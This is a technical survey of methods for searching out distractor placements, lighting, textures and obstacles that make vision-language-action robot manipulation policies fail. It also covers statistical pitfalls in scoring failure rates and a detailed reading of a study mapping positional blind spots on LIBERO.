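# Worst-case search over distractor placement and surface textures against robot manipulation policies

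## Manipulation policies, distractors and two ways to measure failure

A robot manipulation policy is a learned controller that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements of a robot arm and gripper. Researchers usually judge a policy by how often it completes its tasks. Another way is to search, mostly in simulation, for the object arrangement or surface appearance that makes it fail most.

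*Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (An, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why it is worth searching over distractor placements. A distractor is an object that is in view but has no part in the task. With a distractor in one spot on the table, the robot completes its task. When the experimenters move the distractor to another spot and keep the instruction, target, camera and starting arm pose the same, the robot fails.

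Two attempts prove little, because many policies act partly at random and the second attempt could have gone badly by chance. An and colleagues therefore tried placements across the whole workspace and found that the bad ones were next to each other, in patches they call positional blind spots, which chance alone would not produce.

### From images to movements

A camera takes a picture, the policy computes a movement from it, the arm moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Engineers call this a closed loop because each movement changes the next picture. The policy can correct a small error on the next pass, but the error can also carry the arm somewhere the training data never covered, where errors tend to grow. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the starting scene to success or the time limit.

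Many of the policies under test are vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model starts as a vision-language model, a network pretrained on pictures and text, and then learns from robot demonstrations to produce actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a well-known open-source VLA model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 demonstrations. A visual encoder turns the image into numerical summaries of small patches, and a projector maps these into the input space of a language model. At each time step, OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). It outputs seven numbers that describe a small change in the gripper's pose, according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Each number falls into one of 256 bins, and the language model outputs the bin as it would a word. The model therefore computes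 each movement from a new image that includes the distractor.

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, produce the actions differently. Their policy begins with random numbers in the shape of a sequence of arm movements and cleans them up over K rounds. In each round a network ε estimates the noise in the sequence, given the current camera images O, and the policy subtracts some of it:

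A^(k−1) = α · ( A^k − γ · ε(O, A^k, k) + fresh noise )

Here A^k is the sequence with k rounds left, and α and γ control the step size. The robot uses the old images to carry out part of the finished sequence, then takes new images and plans again.

In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, the robot has to push a T-shaped block, and from some positions it can go round either side. The policy commits to one side in each rollout, and the starting noise helps determine which. Two rollouts from exactly the same scene can therefore take different routes, and one may succeed while the other fails.

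Many robot policies are both diffusion policies and VLA models, though people often use the terms as if they were mutually exclusive. "Diffusion" describes how a policy generates actions, while "VLA" refers to the pretrained model it is built on and its use of instructions in words. *ActionCache* (2026) divides VLA models into autoregressive ones, such as OpenVLA, which emit action tokens one at a time, and diffusion-based ones, which refine a whole chunk of movements out of noise. Many recent models use a related method called flow matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise towards a good action. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats diffusion and flow matching as overlapping methods that differ mainly in the path from noise to action, the weighting of the training loss and the rules for sampling. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the model in *ScaleVLA* (2026)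 goes from noise to a chunk of 16 movements in four steps. Octo is harder to classify because its diffusion head sits on a small purpose-built network rather than on an existing vision-language model, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) places it across two of its own categories.

### What the simulator supplies

Searching for scenes where a policy fails takes many rollouts, and on a real robot someone has to put the objects back after each one. Most of this work is therefore done in simulation, much of it on *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark originally built to study robots that learn one task after another. Its 130 tasks run in the Robosuite simulator, and each comes with an instruction, a distribution over starting arrangements, 50 demonstrations by human operators and a test of whether the robot has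 reached the goal.

One group of ten LIBERO tasks, LIBERO-Spatial, already includes a difficult distractor. The robot has to put a bowl on a plate, and there are two identical bowls that differ only in position. *ROBOGATE* (2026) points out that the benchmark lacks adversarial scenes. Researchers add these by keeping LIBERO's tasks and goal tests and changing what else is on the table or how the table looks.

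The goal test is a list of conditions such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open". It returns 1 when every condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each rollout yields a single bit. A rollout scores 0 whether the gripper closes a millimetre to the side of the bowl or the arm moves to the far end of the table. Tests on physical robots are similar. *AutoEval* (2025) also maps the state of the scene to success or failure, and notes that a person conventionally stays for the whole evaluation to reset the objects and score the rollouts.

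A search is hard to guide when each trial yields only one bit, success or failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers older work on testing aircraft and self-driving cars, where engineers often had a graded measure, such as how closely two vehicles passed each other. They could use it to see whether they were getting closer to a collision. A simulator holds the position of every object, so a researcher can construct a graded score for manipulation too, but only after deciding what counts as nearly succeeding.

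### Average, worst case and tail

Write z for a scene, meaning everything the experimenter sets before a rollout starts: object positions, surfaces, light and camera. In An and colleagues' study z is just the position of one distractor. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, use 25 numbers that cover object placement, camera pose, the light source and colours. In either case the basic quantity is

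p(z) = P( the rollout fails | scene z )

The experimenter cannot observe p(z) directly, so they estimate it as c/n, where c is the number of failures in n rollouts of the policy in scene z. With 20 rollouts and a true p(z) of 0.3, the standard error is about ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues run four rollouts per scene, so their estimate can take only five values.

How much randomness p(z) reflects depends on the policy and on how finely z describes the scene. A policy that draws fresh noise for every action can fail on some runs and succeed on others, even when every object starts in exactly the same place. With no random draws in a deterministic simulator, a policy would either always fail or never fail from a given start, so p(z) would lie between 0 and 1 only if z left some detail of the start unspecified.

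The average-case failure rate is the expected value of p(z) when scenes come from some distribution μ:

average = E[ p(z) ], with z drawn from μ

This average estimates how often the robot will fail over many different scenes. Its accuracy depends on how well μ matches those scenes, since changing μ changes the average even for the same robot. An and colleagues take μ to be uniform over all feasible positions of the distractor, which is a sensible convention but isn't based on measurements of where people leave things.

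The worst-case failure rate is the highest value of p(z) in a stated set Z:

worst case = max p(z), over all z in Z

The worst case matters to someone who wants to know whether any permitted scene, however rare, makes the robot fail. It depends on the choice of Z, as the earlier measure depended on μ. If Z includes scenes in which the distractor sits on top of the target, the worst case is 1 and the result is uninformative.

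A search tries finitely many scenes, so it can only give a lower bound on the worst case: some scene in Z is at least as bad as the worst one found. Even that claim requires rerunning the worst scene found, because a scene can fail every trial in a small sample by chance. A scene with a true failure rate of 0.3 fails four times out of four about once in 120 tries, so a search that runs a thousand such scenes four times each will find around eight that fail every trial.

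Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean over the worst few per cent of outcomes, so it lies between the average and the maximum. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applies it to robots that accumulate a safety cost during each episode, or rollout. In the paper's example, a policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the paper's budget of 25, but its mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes is 100.

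That calculation does not carry over directly to manipulation, because a rollout there has no cost that can be large or small, only the one bit. Take the worst tenth of all rollouts. If the robot fails at least 10 per cent of the time, every rollout in that tenth is a failure and the tail mean is 1. If it fails less often, the tail mean is exactly ten times the overall failure rate. Either way the average already contained the information. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) has a more general version of the point: when imperfect runs are rarer than the chosen tail, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. For a useful tail measure one has to rank the scenes by p(z), not the rollouts by outcome, and average over the worst fraction α of them:

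tail mean = (1/α) · ∫ q(u) du, with u from 1−α to 1

where q(u) is the failure rate that a fraction u of scenes, weighted by μ, do not exceed. With α = 1 this is the plain average, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. It tells a tester how bad things are across the difficult part of the range, and one freak scene cannot dominate it unless α is tiny.

In an invented example, a distractor can stand in 100 equally likely positions. The robot fails 5 per cent of the time in 94 of them, 60 per cent of the time in five, and 90 per cent of the time in one. Its average failure rate is 8.6 per cent, but the mean over the worst five positions is 66 per cent and the worst case is 90 per cent. Which figure matters depends a good deal on whether the scene changes between attempts. If somebody moves the distractor at random before every attempt, the owner experiences the 8.6 per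 cent rate, but if the distractor is a kettle that never moves, the owner experiences p(z) for that one position.

### Access to the policy, and what the search is for

A black-box search runs the policy and observes its actions or results, but has no access to its weights or gradients. An and colleagues use the strictest form, in which the search observes only whether each complete rollout succeeded or failed. A white-box search gets far more information from each rollout because it uses the gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the scene would do the most harm.

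White-box methods can be hard to use for two reasons, even on open models such as OpenVLA, whose weights anyone can download. First, Corso and colleagues note that knowledge of a system's internals does not always help, and that testers may have to treat a network with millions or billions of parameters as a black box. Second, a gradient from the outcome back to the position of a mug has to pass through contact physics and image rendering as well as the policy, and ordinary simulators do not provide it. Some methods fall between white-box and black-box. Zhao and colleagues need no gradients and score scenes by success and failure, but they also read the activations of a layer inside the policy to tell scenes apart.

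The same algorithm can be used to test a policy or to attack it, and papers use the language of attack for both. Corso and colleagues use "adversary" to mean the part of the test set-up that chooses the disturbances, which need not involve a malicious person. In practice, testing and attacking differ in which scenes are allowed and how the results are used. An attacker may craft any input that makes the policy fail, including patterns that would never occur by accident. A tester wants scenes that could plausibly arise and in which the task is still feasible, since failing an impossible task is not evidence of a flaw in the policy.

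Zhao and colleagues go further and set a scene's score to zero if all four rollouts fail. They want scenes where the robot fails often but sometimes succeeds, because they retrain it on its own successes. An attacker would keep the scenes where every rollout fails. Because their search discards those scenes by design, it does not maximize p(z), and its results do not estimate the worst case.

### Origins

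Two earlier systems established the pattern of generating hard scenes and training on them. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) presented DRAGEN, which altered the shapes of objects until a grasping policy was likely to struggle with them. The simulator offered no gradients, so Ren and Majumdar trained a second network to predict how poorly the policy would do on each object and followed that network's gradient. After retraining, a real arm picked up 95 to 97.5 per cent of 40 common objects, against 90 per cent for policies trained on randomly assembled shapes. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) used a white-box method, making every stage differentiable, from the image generator to the planner and the controller, so that gradients could be used to alter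 the scene. In the manipulation task, an arm had to reach a blue ball without touching red boxes, and the search moved the boxes in around the ball. Retraining on such scenes cut the control cost by 29 per cent compared with ordinary image augmentation, in simulated test layouts with larger boxes than the training set contained.

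## Which scenes the search may propose and how it scores them

A search can vary only the parts of a scene that the experimenter has expressed as numbers. An and colleagues vary two, the x and y position of one distractor, and a seven-by-seven grid can cover the whole table with 49 cells. Zhao and colleagues vary 25 numbers, and a grid with seven steps along each would have about 10^21 cells. That is too many to test, so an algorithm has to choose which ones to try.

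Other papers vary other parts of the scene. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) searches over the rotation of objects, the lighting, and the position of a flat picture on the table, changing one of these at a time. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) and *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) also vary the number and choice of distractors, but sample scenes at random instead of searching. The attack in *UniTexture* (2026) repaints a single object.

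| Part of the scene | Numbers it takes | Who varies it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Position of one distractor | 2 (x and y) | An and colleagues |
| Orientation of an object | 3 (yaw, pitch and roll) | Liu and colleagues |
| Camera | 6 (three for position, three for orientation) | Zhao and colleagues |
| Light | 3 (position), or 4 (centre x and y, radius, intensity) | Zhao and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
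| Table colour | 3 (red, green, blue), plus 3 for the colour of reflections | Zhao and colleagues |
| Flat picture on the table | 2 (x and y) | Liu and colleagues |
| Number and identity of distractors | a whole number, and a choice from a list for each object | Rasouli and colleagues; Li and colleagues |
| Texture of one object | height × width × 3 | *UniTexture* |

In Zhao and colleagues' search, the camera, the light and the two colours take 15 of the 25 numbers. The remaining ten are enough for the x and y coordinates of five objects.

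The number and identity of distractors are discrete choices, so an optimiser that works by small steps can't search over them easily. Rasouli and colleagues, for example, pick between one and 12 objects from a set of 61. The searches here mostly use a fixed set of objects and move them around. Textures vary smoothly, but even a small one of 256 by 256 pixels takes 196,608 numbers to describe. *UniTexture* searches this large space using the gradients of the policy. Two other methods don't need those gradients. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) changes every pixel at once in random directions and compares just two evaluations, while *DMT-Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of an image generator, the compressed codes from which the generator builds a picture. A search can also change the shape of objects. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues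 (2025) deformed objects in simulation until policies failed on them. Physical versions of such shapes cut a real arm's success rate from 90 per cent to as low as 22.5 per cent.

Each number also needs a range, and its width matters. Zhao and colleagues generated 800 scenes by drawing the numbers uniformly from their whole valid ranges. π0-FAST, one of the VLA models they test, failed so consistently that it had no scenes with both successes and failures. The more robust π0.5, from the same family, had about 179. A worst-case search over ranges that wide would find a total failure almost immediately, and the result would be uninformative.

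### When a scene is fair

A failure only counts against the policy if a competent robot could have done the task. The easiest feasibility check is that objects do not overlap. Simulators often allow two objects to be placed in the same space, and the physics engine then pushes them apart when the rollout starts. Li and colleagues keep distractors at least 5 cm apart. Rasouli and colleagues also require a minimum gap between objects, and they leave room around the target for the gripper to reach it.

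The instruction must also stay true and pick out one object. If the task is to fetch the spoon, a second spoon on the table makes it unclear what counts as success, so Rasouli and colleagues leave out distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous. Rearranging the objects can also make the instruction false. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "pick up bowl next to plate", where the search proposes a layout with the bowl far from the plate. They repair such layouts with an optimisation program that moves the objects as little as possible, because discarding them would waste many proposals.

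To see how a repair of this kind works, suppose "next to" means that the centres are at most 20 cm apart. (These numbers are invented.) The search puts the plate at x = 0 and the bowl at x = 30 cm, so the gap has to shrink by 10 cm. The program minimises the sum of the squared changes:

- move only the bowl, by 10 cm: cost 10² = 100
- move the bowl and the plate 5 cm each: cost 5² + 5² = 50

The second repair is the smaller change, and no other way of splitting the 10 cm gives a smaller one. It puts the plate at x = 5 and the bowl at x = 25, exactly 20 cm apart, which is just close enough for the bowl to count as next to the plate. The rest of the proposed scene stays the same. A full set of rules would also stop the bowl from overlapping the plate and would keep the second, identical bowl in LIBERO-Spatial more than 20 cm from the plate, since otherwise the instruction would describe both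 bowls. The policy then runs in the repaired scene, so any failure is recorded for the repaired coordinates, not the ones the search first proposed.

Solvability is harder to establish. One approach is to write rules that make it likely. Rasouli and colleagues discard scenes in which distractors hide more than half of the target from the camera or the robot has no way to grasp the target. Another approach is to solve the task with something other than the policy. Li and colleagues used a motion planner, a program that computes a collision-free path from the known geometry, to produce 100 demonstrations in cluttered scenes for each of their 80 tasks. These demonstrations show that tasks in this kind of clutter are often solvable, but not that any particular test scene is.

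A single success by the policy itself is also good evidence that a scene is solvable. But if the policy fails four times out of four, the task could be impossible or the policy could be hopeless at it, and testers are looking for the second case. A motion planner with full information about the scene can often distinguish the two.

Some existing searches set loose limits on which scenes count as fair. Liu and colleagues let objects take any orientation, including that of a knocked-over cup, because these orientations are physically possible. But a cup on its side may not allow the grasp that the task needs, so some of the resulting failures may reveal little about the policy. Goel and colleagues restrict their search to deformations that leave the object physically plausible, and in a stricter version they also cap the average distance that displaced points may move.

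### Changing the picture or blocking the arm

If a mug stands between the gripper and the bowl and the robot fails, the mug may have changed the camera image in a way that disrupted the policy, or the arm may have hit the mug. The first is a fault in how the policy uses its camera and the second is a fault in obstacle avoidance, so they call for different remedies.

Attacks on motion planners show the effect of blocking alone, because a motion planner takes the scene's geometry as its input and cannot be distracted by an object's appearance. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) places boxes 5 cm wide where they will be most in the way. The method samples 15,000 collision-free arm postures and records which small cubes of space the arm fills in each, giving more weight to postures with good freedom of movement and plenty of clearance. This produces a heatmap of the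 space the arm most often needs. The method then adds one box at a time, placing each where it covers the most of the heatmap that earlier boxes have left uncovered. The boxes must stay at least 10 cm from the starting posture and from the goal. The method never consults the planner under attack.

With five boxes placed this way, all three planners failed in all 500 runs, in each of three scenes. With five boxes placed at random, they succeeded in 73 to 99 per cent of runs. Tang and colleagues explicitly try to leave no path, and they seem to get close, though a planner's failure to find a path in five seconds doesn't prove that none exists. Their goal is sensible for an attacker, but a scene with no path is almost by definition unfair as a test.

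The same kind of placement worked on VLA models, whose success rates fell as follows:

| Boxes | OpenVLA, random places | OpenVLA, chosen places | π0.5, random places | π0.5, chosen places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 34.0% | 58.6% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 0% | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 43.2% | 0% | 52.2% | 0% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that planners and learned policies share a physical weakness, since both have to move an arm through the same space. This surely explains some of OpenVLA's failures but, if the scenes were comparable, not all of them. With three boxes in the chosen places, the planners still found a path in 22 to 65 per cent of runs, depending on the scene and planner, while OpenVLA never succeeded. OpenVLA may be bad at going round obstacles, or the three extra boxes in the picture may have disrupted its control of the arm. Tang and colleagues saw the VLA-driven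 arm hesitate near a box, drift into it and get stuck, which is consistent with either explanation.

The positional blind spots that An and colleagues found could also come from the distractor blocking the arm, since they report no contact log and no control in which it couldn't. They find that the bad regions lie in different places for different policies, and conclude that the task layout alone doesn't determine them. This is weak evidence against pure blocking, because two policies can reach for the same bowl along different paths and a mug might block only one of them. Zhao and colleagues don't report contacts either, and their search changes objects, camera, light and colours together, which makes the cause of a given failure even harder to identify.

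The cleanest control would be a distractor that appears in the camera image but that the arm can pass through. This is easy to arrange in simulation because, as Ji, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie*, a simulated object has a visual mesh for drawing it and a separate collision mesh for the physics. Removing a mug's collision mesh leaves an image that can't block the arm, and removing its visual mesh leaves an invisible obstacle. Suppose the robot fails 5 per cent of the time with no mug, 25 per cent with the visual mesh alone, 10 per cent with the collision mesh alone and 40 per cent with both. The image alone then adds 20 percentage points and the obstruction alone adds five. The remaining ten points appear only when both are present, for instance because the image draws the arm towards the mug and the arm then hits it.

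None of the papers on the searches described here reports a control like this, though it would take little effort to run. Its flaw is that once the gripper passes through the ghost, the camera image looks like nothing in the training data. Ordinary distractors can also cause problems, because their collision meshes are usually rough approximations. Ji and colleagues point out that the mesh need not match the visible shape, so a simulated arm can bump into what looks like empty air.

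A flat picture on the table also removes blocking. Liu and colleagues move ordinary images such as barcodes around the table's texture, and in the worst places they found, the failure rate of π0.5 rose from 4 per cent to 46 per cent on average. Appearance alone can therefore cause many failures. This result may not hold for a mug, since a barcode has no height, hides nothing behind it and may be a stranger input for the policy than any mug. *RefCloth* (2026) puts its adversarial pattern on a cloth with a fixed shape and position, and tests the policy on the original scene, with a plain cloth and with the adversarial cloth. Comparing the last two separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of the cloth's presence. *DMT-Attack* also changes only the texture of the tabletop.

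Logging contacts works with ordinary solid distractors, but its usefulness depends on what counts as a contact. Rasouli and colleagues count any touch. CogACT, one of the VLA models they test, succeeded in 48 per cent of cluttered scenes, but in only about 10 per cent did it succeed without touching anything it shouldn't. Their figures imply that it touched something in 95 per cent of its failures and 79 per cent of its successes. If contact is nearly as common in successes as in failures, finding it in a failed rollout doesn't do much to explain the failure.

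Li and colleagues set a higher threshold for collisions. They log one when an object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about six degrees), or when the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 newtons. They also deliberately put distractors in the space that the arm sweeps through in a successful demonstration. Even so, their figures imply that only 45 to 58 per cent of failures in clutter involved a collision, depending on the model. In some of the other failures, the arm may have swerved to avoid an object and failed later, but it would be surprising if this explained all of them. Conversely, a logged collision may result from a visual error: a policy may mistake a bottle for its target, reach for it and knock it over. Recording the time of each collision would help, because one could then check whether the arm had already gone off course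 before it touched anything.

### What the search scores

The simplest score for a scene is how often the policy fails in it, which An and colleagues use. This measures the outcome people care about, but it counts a run as a success even if the policy knocks over a bottle before putting the bowl on the plate. The search could instead look for scenes with a low rate of success without collision, which Li and colleagues measure as the average of G(1 − C), where G is 1 for success and C is 1 if there was a collision. Both scores use binary outcomes, so they can't guide the search in a region where the policy always succeeds.

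Deviation from normal actions gives a smoother signal. The experimenter records the policy's actions in the unchanged scene and measures how far its actions in the new scene differ from them. But there is often more than one good way to do a task. A policy that goes round the left side of a box instead of the right deviates a lot and may still succeed, so Liu and colleagues add a large bonus for actual failure. They measure deviation by the cosine of the angle between the two actions, which ignores length. An arm that moves in the right direction at half speed therefore shows no deviation, even if it fails by running out of time.

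An attacker may want the policy to make a particular mistake. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) tests objects designed to attract the gripper, and counts a reach when the gripper comes within 10 cm of the object and no other object is closer. In one real-world condition, with the object moving, the attack hit its chosen target in 47 per cent of trials and met a looser criterion for success in 60 per cent. A search that rewarded only hits on the chosen target would miss the additional successes. It could also count a harmless pass as a reach, since 10 cm is a generous distance for a gripper. *UniTexture* uses a narrower score, based on how close the policy's next action is to one the attacker picked. This is convenient for computing gradients, but one bad action may not cause the task to fail, because the policy may recover on the next image.

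Zhao and colleagues' rule that a scene scores zero when all four rollouts fail changes which scenes look worst. With a true failure rate of p, the expected score works out as

p − p⁴

because all four rollouts fail with probability p⁴, and in that case the scene loses the full point it would otherwise have earned. This is highest at p ≈ 0.63. A scene with a true failure rate of 0.9 fails all four rollouts about two times in three and so usually scores zero, the same as a scene that never fails.

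### Scenes that look bad by luck

Whatever the score, it comes from a handful of rollouts, and a search looks at a lot of scenes. Take again a scene with a true failure rate of 0.3. It rarely fails all four of its rollouts, but the chance that it fails at least three is

4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.084

or about 8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues give each search 3,200 rollouts, which is 800 scenes at four rollouts each. If all 800 had a true failure rate of 0.3, about 67 of them would still look severe. Someone who looked only at those 67 would report failure rates of 75 per cent or more, and there wouldn't be a single bad scene among them.

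A real search would presumably also find some bad scenes. Suppose 40 of the 800 scenes have a true failure rate of 0.8 and the other 760 have a rate of 0.3. In four trials per scene, the policy would fail at least three times on about 33 of the bad scenes and about 64 of the ordinary ones, so about two thirds of the scenes that look severe would be ordinary scenes that scored badly by chance.

The experimenter has to run the listed scenes again with new random draws and estimate their failure rates from the new rollouts only, because the original four rollouts were used to select each scene. In the example, running each of the 97 scenes 20 more times would take about 1,900 rollouts. Keeping only the scenes where the policy fails in at least 12 of the 20 would retain nearly all of the 33 bad scenes and, on average, fewer than one ordinary scene.

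Even after that, the highest failure rate on the list is too high. Among 33 scenes that each have a true failure rate of 80 per cent, the worst-looking one will most likely fail 19 of its 20 fresh rollouts, so it would be wrong to report a worst case of 95 per cent. If the headline result is about one scene, that scene needs another batch of fresh rollouts.

Zhao and colleagues' results appear to include an example of this. They set aside a fifth of the adversarial scenes that each method found and tested the policies on them with four rollouts per scene. A scene counted as adversarial only if the policy failed at least one rollout in four, so the failure rate at selection was at least 25 per cent. In the later test, π0.5 failed about 23 per cent of rollouts on the scenes from random sampling.

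Noise can also affect which scenes the search tries next. An and colleagues compared an even spread of rollouts with a method that tries each cell of the table five times, then spends the rest of its budget on the ten cells that look worst. The second method found the blind spots less accurately, and they suggest that it committed too early to cells with unreliable estimates. Goel and colleagues reduce the problem by testing each deformed shape in many simulated environments at once, each with a different random starting pose for the object. This gives a steadier score, but because the score is an average over poses, the search can miss a shape that fails badly in only one pose.

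## Mapping where a single distractor causes failure

Because An and colleagues vary only the position of one distractor, they can test the whole table and don't have to decide where to look. They define a positional blind spot as a region B in which the failure rate exceeds the average over the whole workspace W by at least some margin δ:

mean of p(z) over B ≥ mean of p(z) over W + δ

This definition is relative to the policy's failure rate at other distractor positions. A policy has no blind spot if it fails 60 per cent of the time wherever the distractor is, but it may well have one if it fails 2 per cent of the time in most places and 30 per cent in one corner.

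### Counting failures on a grid

The search runs the policy 20 times with the distractor in each cell of the seven-by-seven grid, which makes 980 rollouts. It then compares two hypotheses about each cell. Under H0 the cell has the same failure rate as the rest of the table, and under H1 the cell has a rate of its own. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better H1 fits the results:

LLR = ln L(H1) − ln L(H0)

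L is the probability of the observed results under a hypothesis, with the failure rates set to whatever fits best. For c failures in n rollouts at a failure rate of p,

ln L = c · ln p + (n − c) · ln(1 − p)

H0 needs one such term for the whole table, and H1 needs two, one for the cell and one for everything else.

In an invented example, the policy fails 14 times out of 20 in one cell and 192 times out of 960 across the other 48 cells. The failure rates are 0.7 in that cell, 0.2 elsewhere and 206/980 ≈ 0.21 overall.

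- H1, the cell: 14 · ln 0.7 + 6 · ln 0.3 ≈ −12.2
- H1, the rest: 192 · ln 0.2 + 768 · ln 0.8 ≈ −480.4
- H0, the whole table: 206 · ln 0.21 + 774 · ln 0.79 ≈ −503.9

The log-likelihood ratio is −12.2 − 480.4 + 503.9 ≈ 11.3, so the results are more than 80,000 times as likely under H1 as under H0. A cell where the policy fails unusually rarely would also fit H1 better than H0. To exclude such cells, the test is one-sided and sets the score to zero unless the failure rate is higher inside the cell than outside.

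A cell with eight failures out of 20 on the same table scores only about 1.9. If every cell had a true failure rate of 21 per cent, about two of the 49 would reach eight failures by chance, but the probability of any given cell reaching 14 would be about three in a million.

The search ranks the cells by this score and returns the top seven. Since every cell gets exactly 20 rollouts, ranking them by number of failures would give the same order. The ratio becomes useful when cells have different numbers of rollouts, or when the strength of the evidence against a cell matters.

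### The map that serves as the answer key

To check the search's results, An and colleagues mapped the workspace in much more detail, dividing it into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 squares, each about the size of the distractor's footprint. They say the search takes about a tenth as many rollouts as this exhaustive evaluation, so the full map must have taken around 9,800 rollouts, or 50 per square.

An and colleagues then computed the same log-likelihood ratio for each square, sorted the positive scores from highest to lowest, and used the Kneedle algorithm to find the bend where the sorted curve stops falling steeply. The squares before the bend form the reference region. This step doesn't use the margin δ from the definition. A square just past the bend may be nearly as bad as one just before it, but it counts as safe when they score a search.

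The search and the answer key use the same statistic. This is less circular than it sounds because, with equal numbers of rollouts, the statistic only ranks places by how often the policy fails there, as any sensible search would. But the check only shows whether 20 rollouts in each large cell recover the pattern that 50 rollouts in each small square produce. The small squares have sampling error too. At a true failure rate of 0.3, the standard error with 50 rollouts is about 6.5 percentage points.

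### What the maps look like

An and colleagues mapped the failures of five VLA models on LIBERO: π0, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT (a version of OpenVLA with a faster fine-tuning recipe), UniVLA and the small model VLA-Adapter. They also mapped all but VLA-Adapter on a second simulated benchmark, VLA-Arena. Averaged over all distractor positions, failure rates ranged from 15 per cent for UniVLA on LIBERO to 58 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT on VLA-Arena.

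To measure whether the bad squares lie together, they used Moran's I, a standard statistic for spatial clustering:

I = (N / Σ w_ij) · Σ w_ij (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

N is the number of squares, x_i is the score of square i, x̄ is the mean score, and w_ij is 1 if squares i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. The product in the middle is positive when two neighbours both score above average or both score below it. For four squares in a row, I is about 0.33 if the scores are 10, 10, 0 and 0, and −1 if they are 10, 0, 10 and 0. On a 14-by-14 map with the scores shuffled at random, the value of I would nearly always be within about 0.1 of zero.

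On LIBERO it ranged from 0.49 to 0.86. The table gives those results and the approximate size of each reference region, which you can calculate from the accuracy scores An and colleagues report.

| Model | Failure rate over all positions | Moran's I | Reference region, share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 27% | 0.70 | 12% |
| π0.5 | 31% | 0.86 | 11% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 33% | 0.75 | 21% |
| UniVLA | 15% | 0.49 | 4% |
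| VLA-Adapter | 36% | 0.55 | 11% |

The clustering is strong evidence that the position of the distractor matters, though it doesn't rule out that the distractor simply blocks the arm.

An and colleagues take the differences between the models' maps as a sign that blind spots depend on the architecture. These maps can't easily establish that, because the models also differ in their training data. When π0.5 is fine-tuned for LIBERO, Moran's I is 0.86 and the overall failure rate is 31 per cent. When it is fine-tuned for VLA-Arena, I is only 0.21 and the failure rate is 36 per cent. The architecture is the same, so either the fine-tuning data or the tasks must have changed the pattern. The VLA-Arena checkpoint also fails more often, though its failures are more spread out, so a policy with weak blind spots isn't necessarily better.

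### How bad the blind spots are

The failure rates in the table are averages over all positions. Finding the worst case requires the rate inside the blind spots, which An and colleagues' tables omit but which can be estimated from their other figures.

The seven cells that the search returns cover 28 of the 196 small squares. For π0.5, the precision is 0.75, so 21 of those 28 squares belong to the reference region. The recall is 0.95, so those 21 squares make up 95 per cent of the reference region, which must contain 22 squares. An and colleagues also report an LLR of 950 for this model. If that score is for the whole region and based on all 9,800 rollouts, π0.5 must have failed about 90 per cent of the time with the distractor inside the region and about 24 per cent with it outside. The same calculation for the other four models gives failure rates inside the region of roughly 75 to 90 per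 cent.

These estimates depend on a guess about how An and colleagues computed the score, but the high failure rate outside the blind spots doesn't. Even if π0.5 had failed every rollout with the distractor in those 22 squares, it would still have had to fail 22 per cent of the time elsewhere to reach 31 per cent overall. At least 60 per cent of its failures therefore happened with the distractor outside the blind spots.

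Whether 22 per cent is high depends on how often π0.5 fails with no distractor, and An and colleagues' tables don't include that baseline either. In a separate benchmark, *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), π0.5 failed 2.8 per cent of the time in unmodified scenes from 40 LIBERO tasks, compared with 3.0 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and 7.5 per cent for π0. The comparison between studies is rough because they may have used different tasks, but the large gap suggests that adding a distractor does considerable harm over much of the table and even more in the blind spots.

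*LIBERO-VPro* also hints at which positions are likely to cause failure. Its models coped well with distractors that merely resembled the target, but did badly when a distractor broke the spatial layout they knew from training. Some blind spots may therefore lie where the target usually stood in the demonstrations. An and colleagues could check this by laying their maps over the starting positions in LIBERO's training data.

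### Why the even spread won

An and colleagues compared their grid with two other ways of spending 980 rollouts. Random sampling draws positions uniformly from the workspace. Adaptive sampling, the two-step method mentioned earlier, spends 245 rollouts on its first pass of five per cell and the other 735 on the ten worst-looking cells. Each method returns seven cells. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

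F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Even grid | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| π0.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| UniVLA | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Mean | 0.678 | 0.500 | 0.410 |

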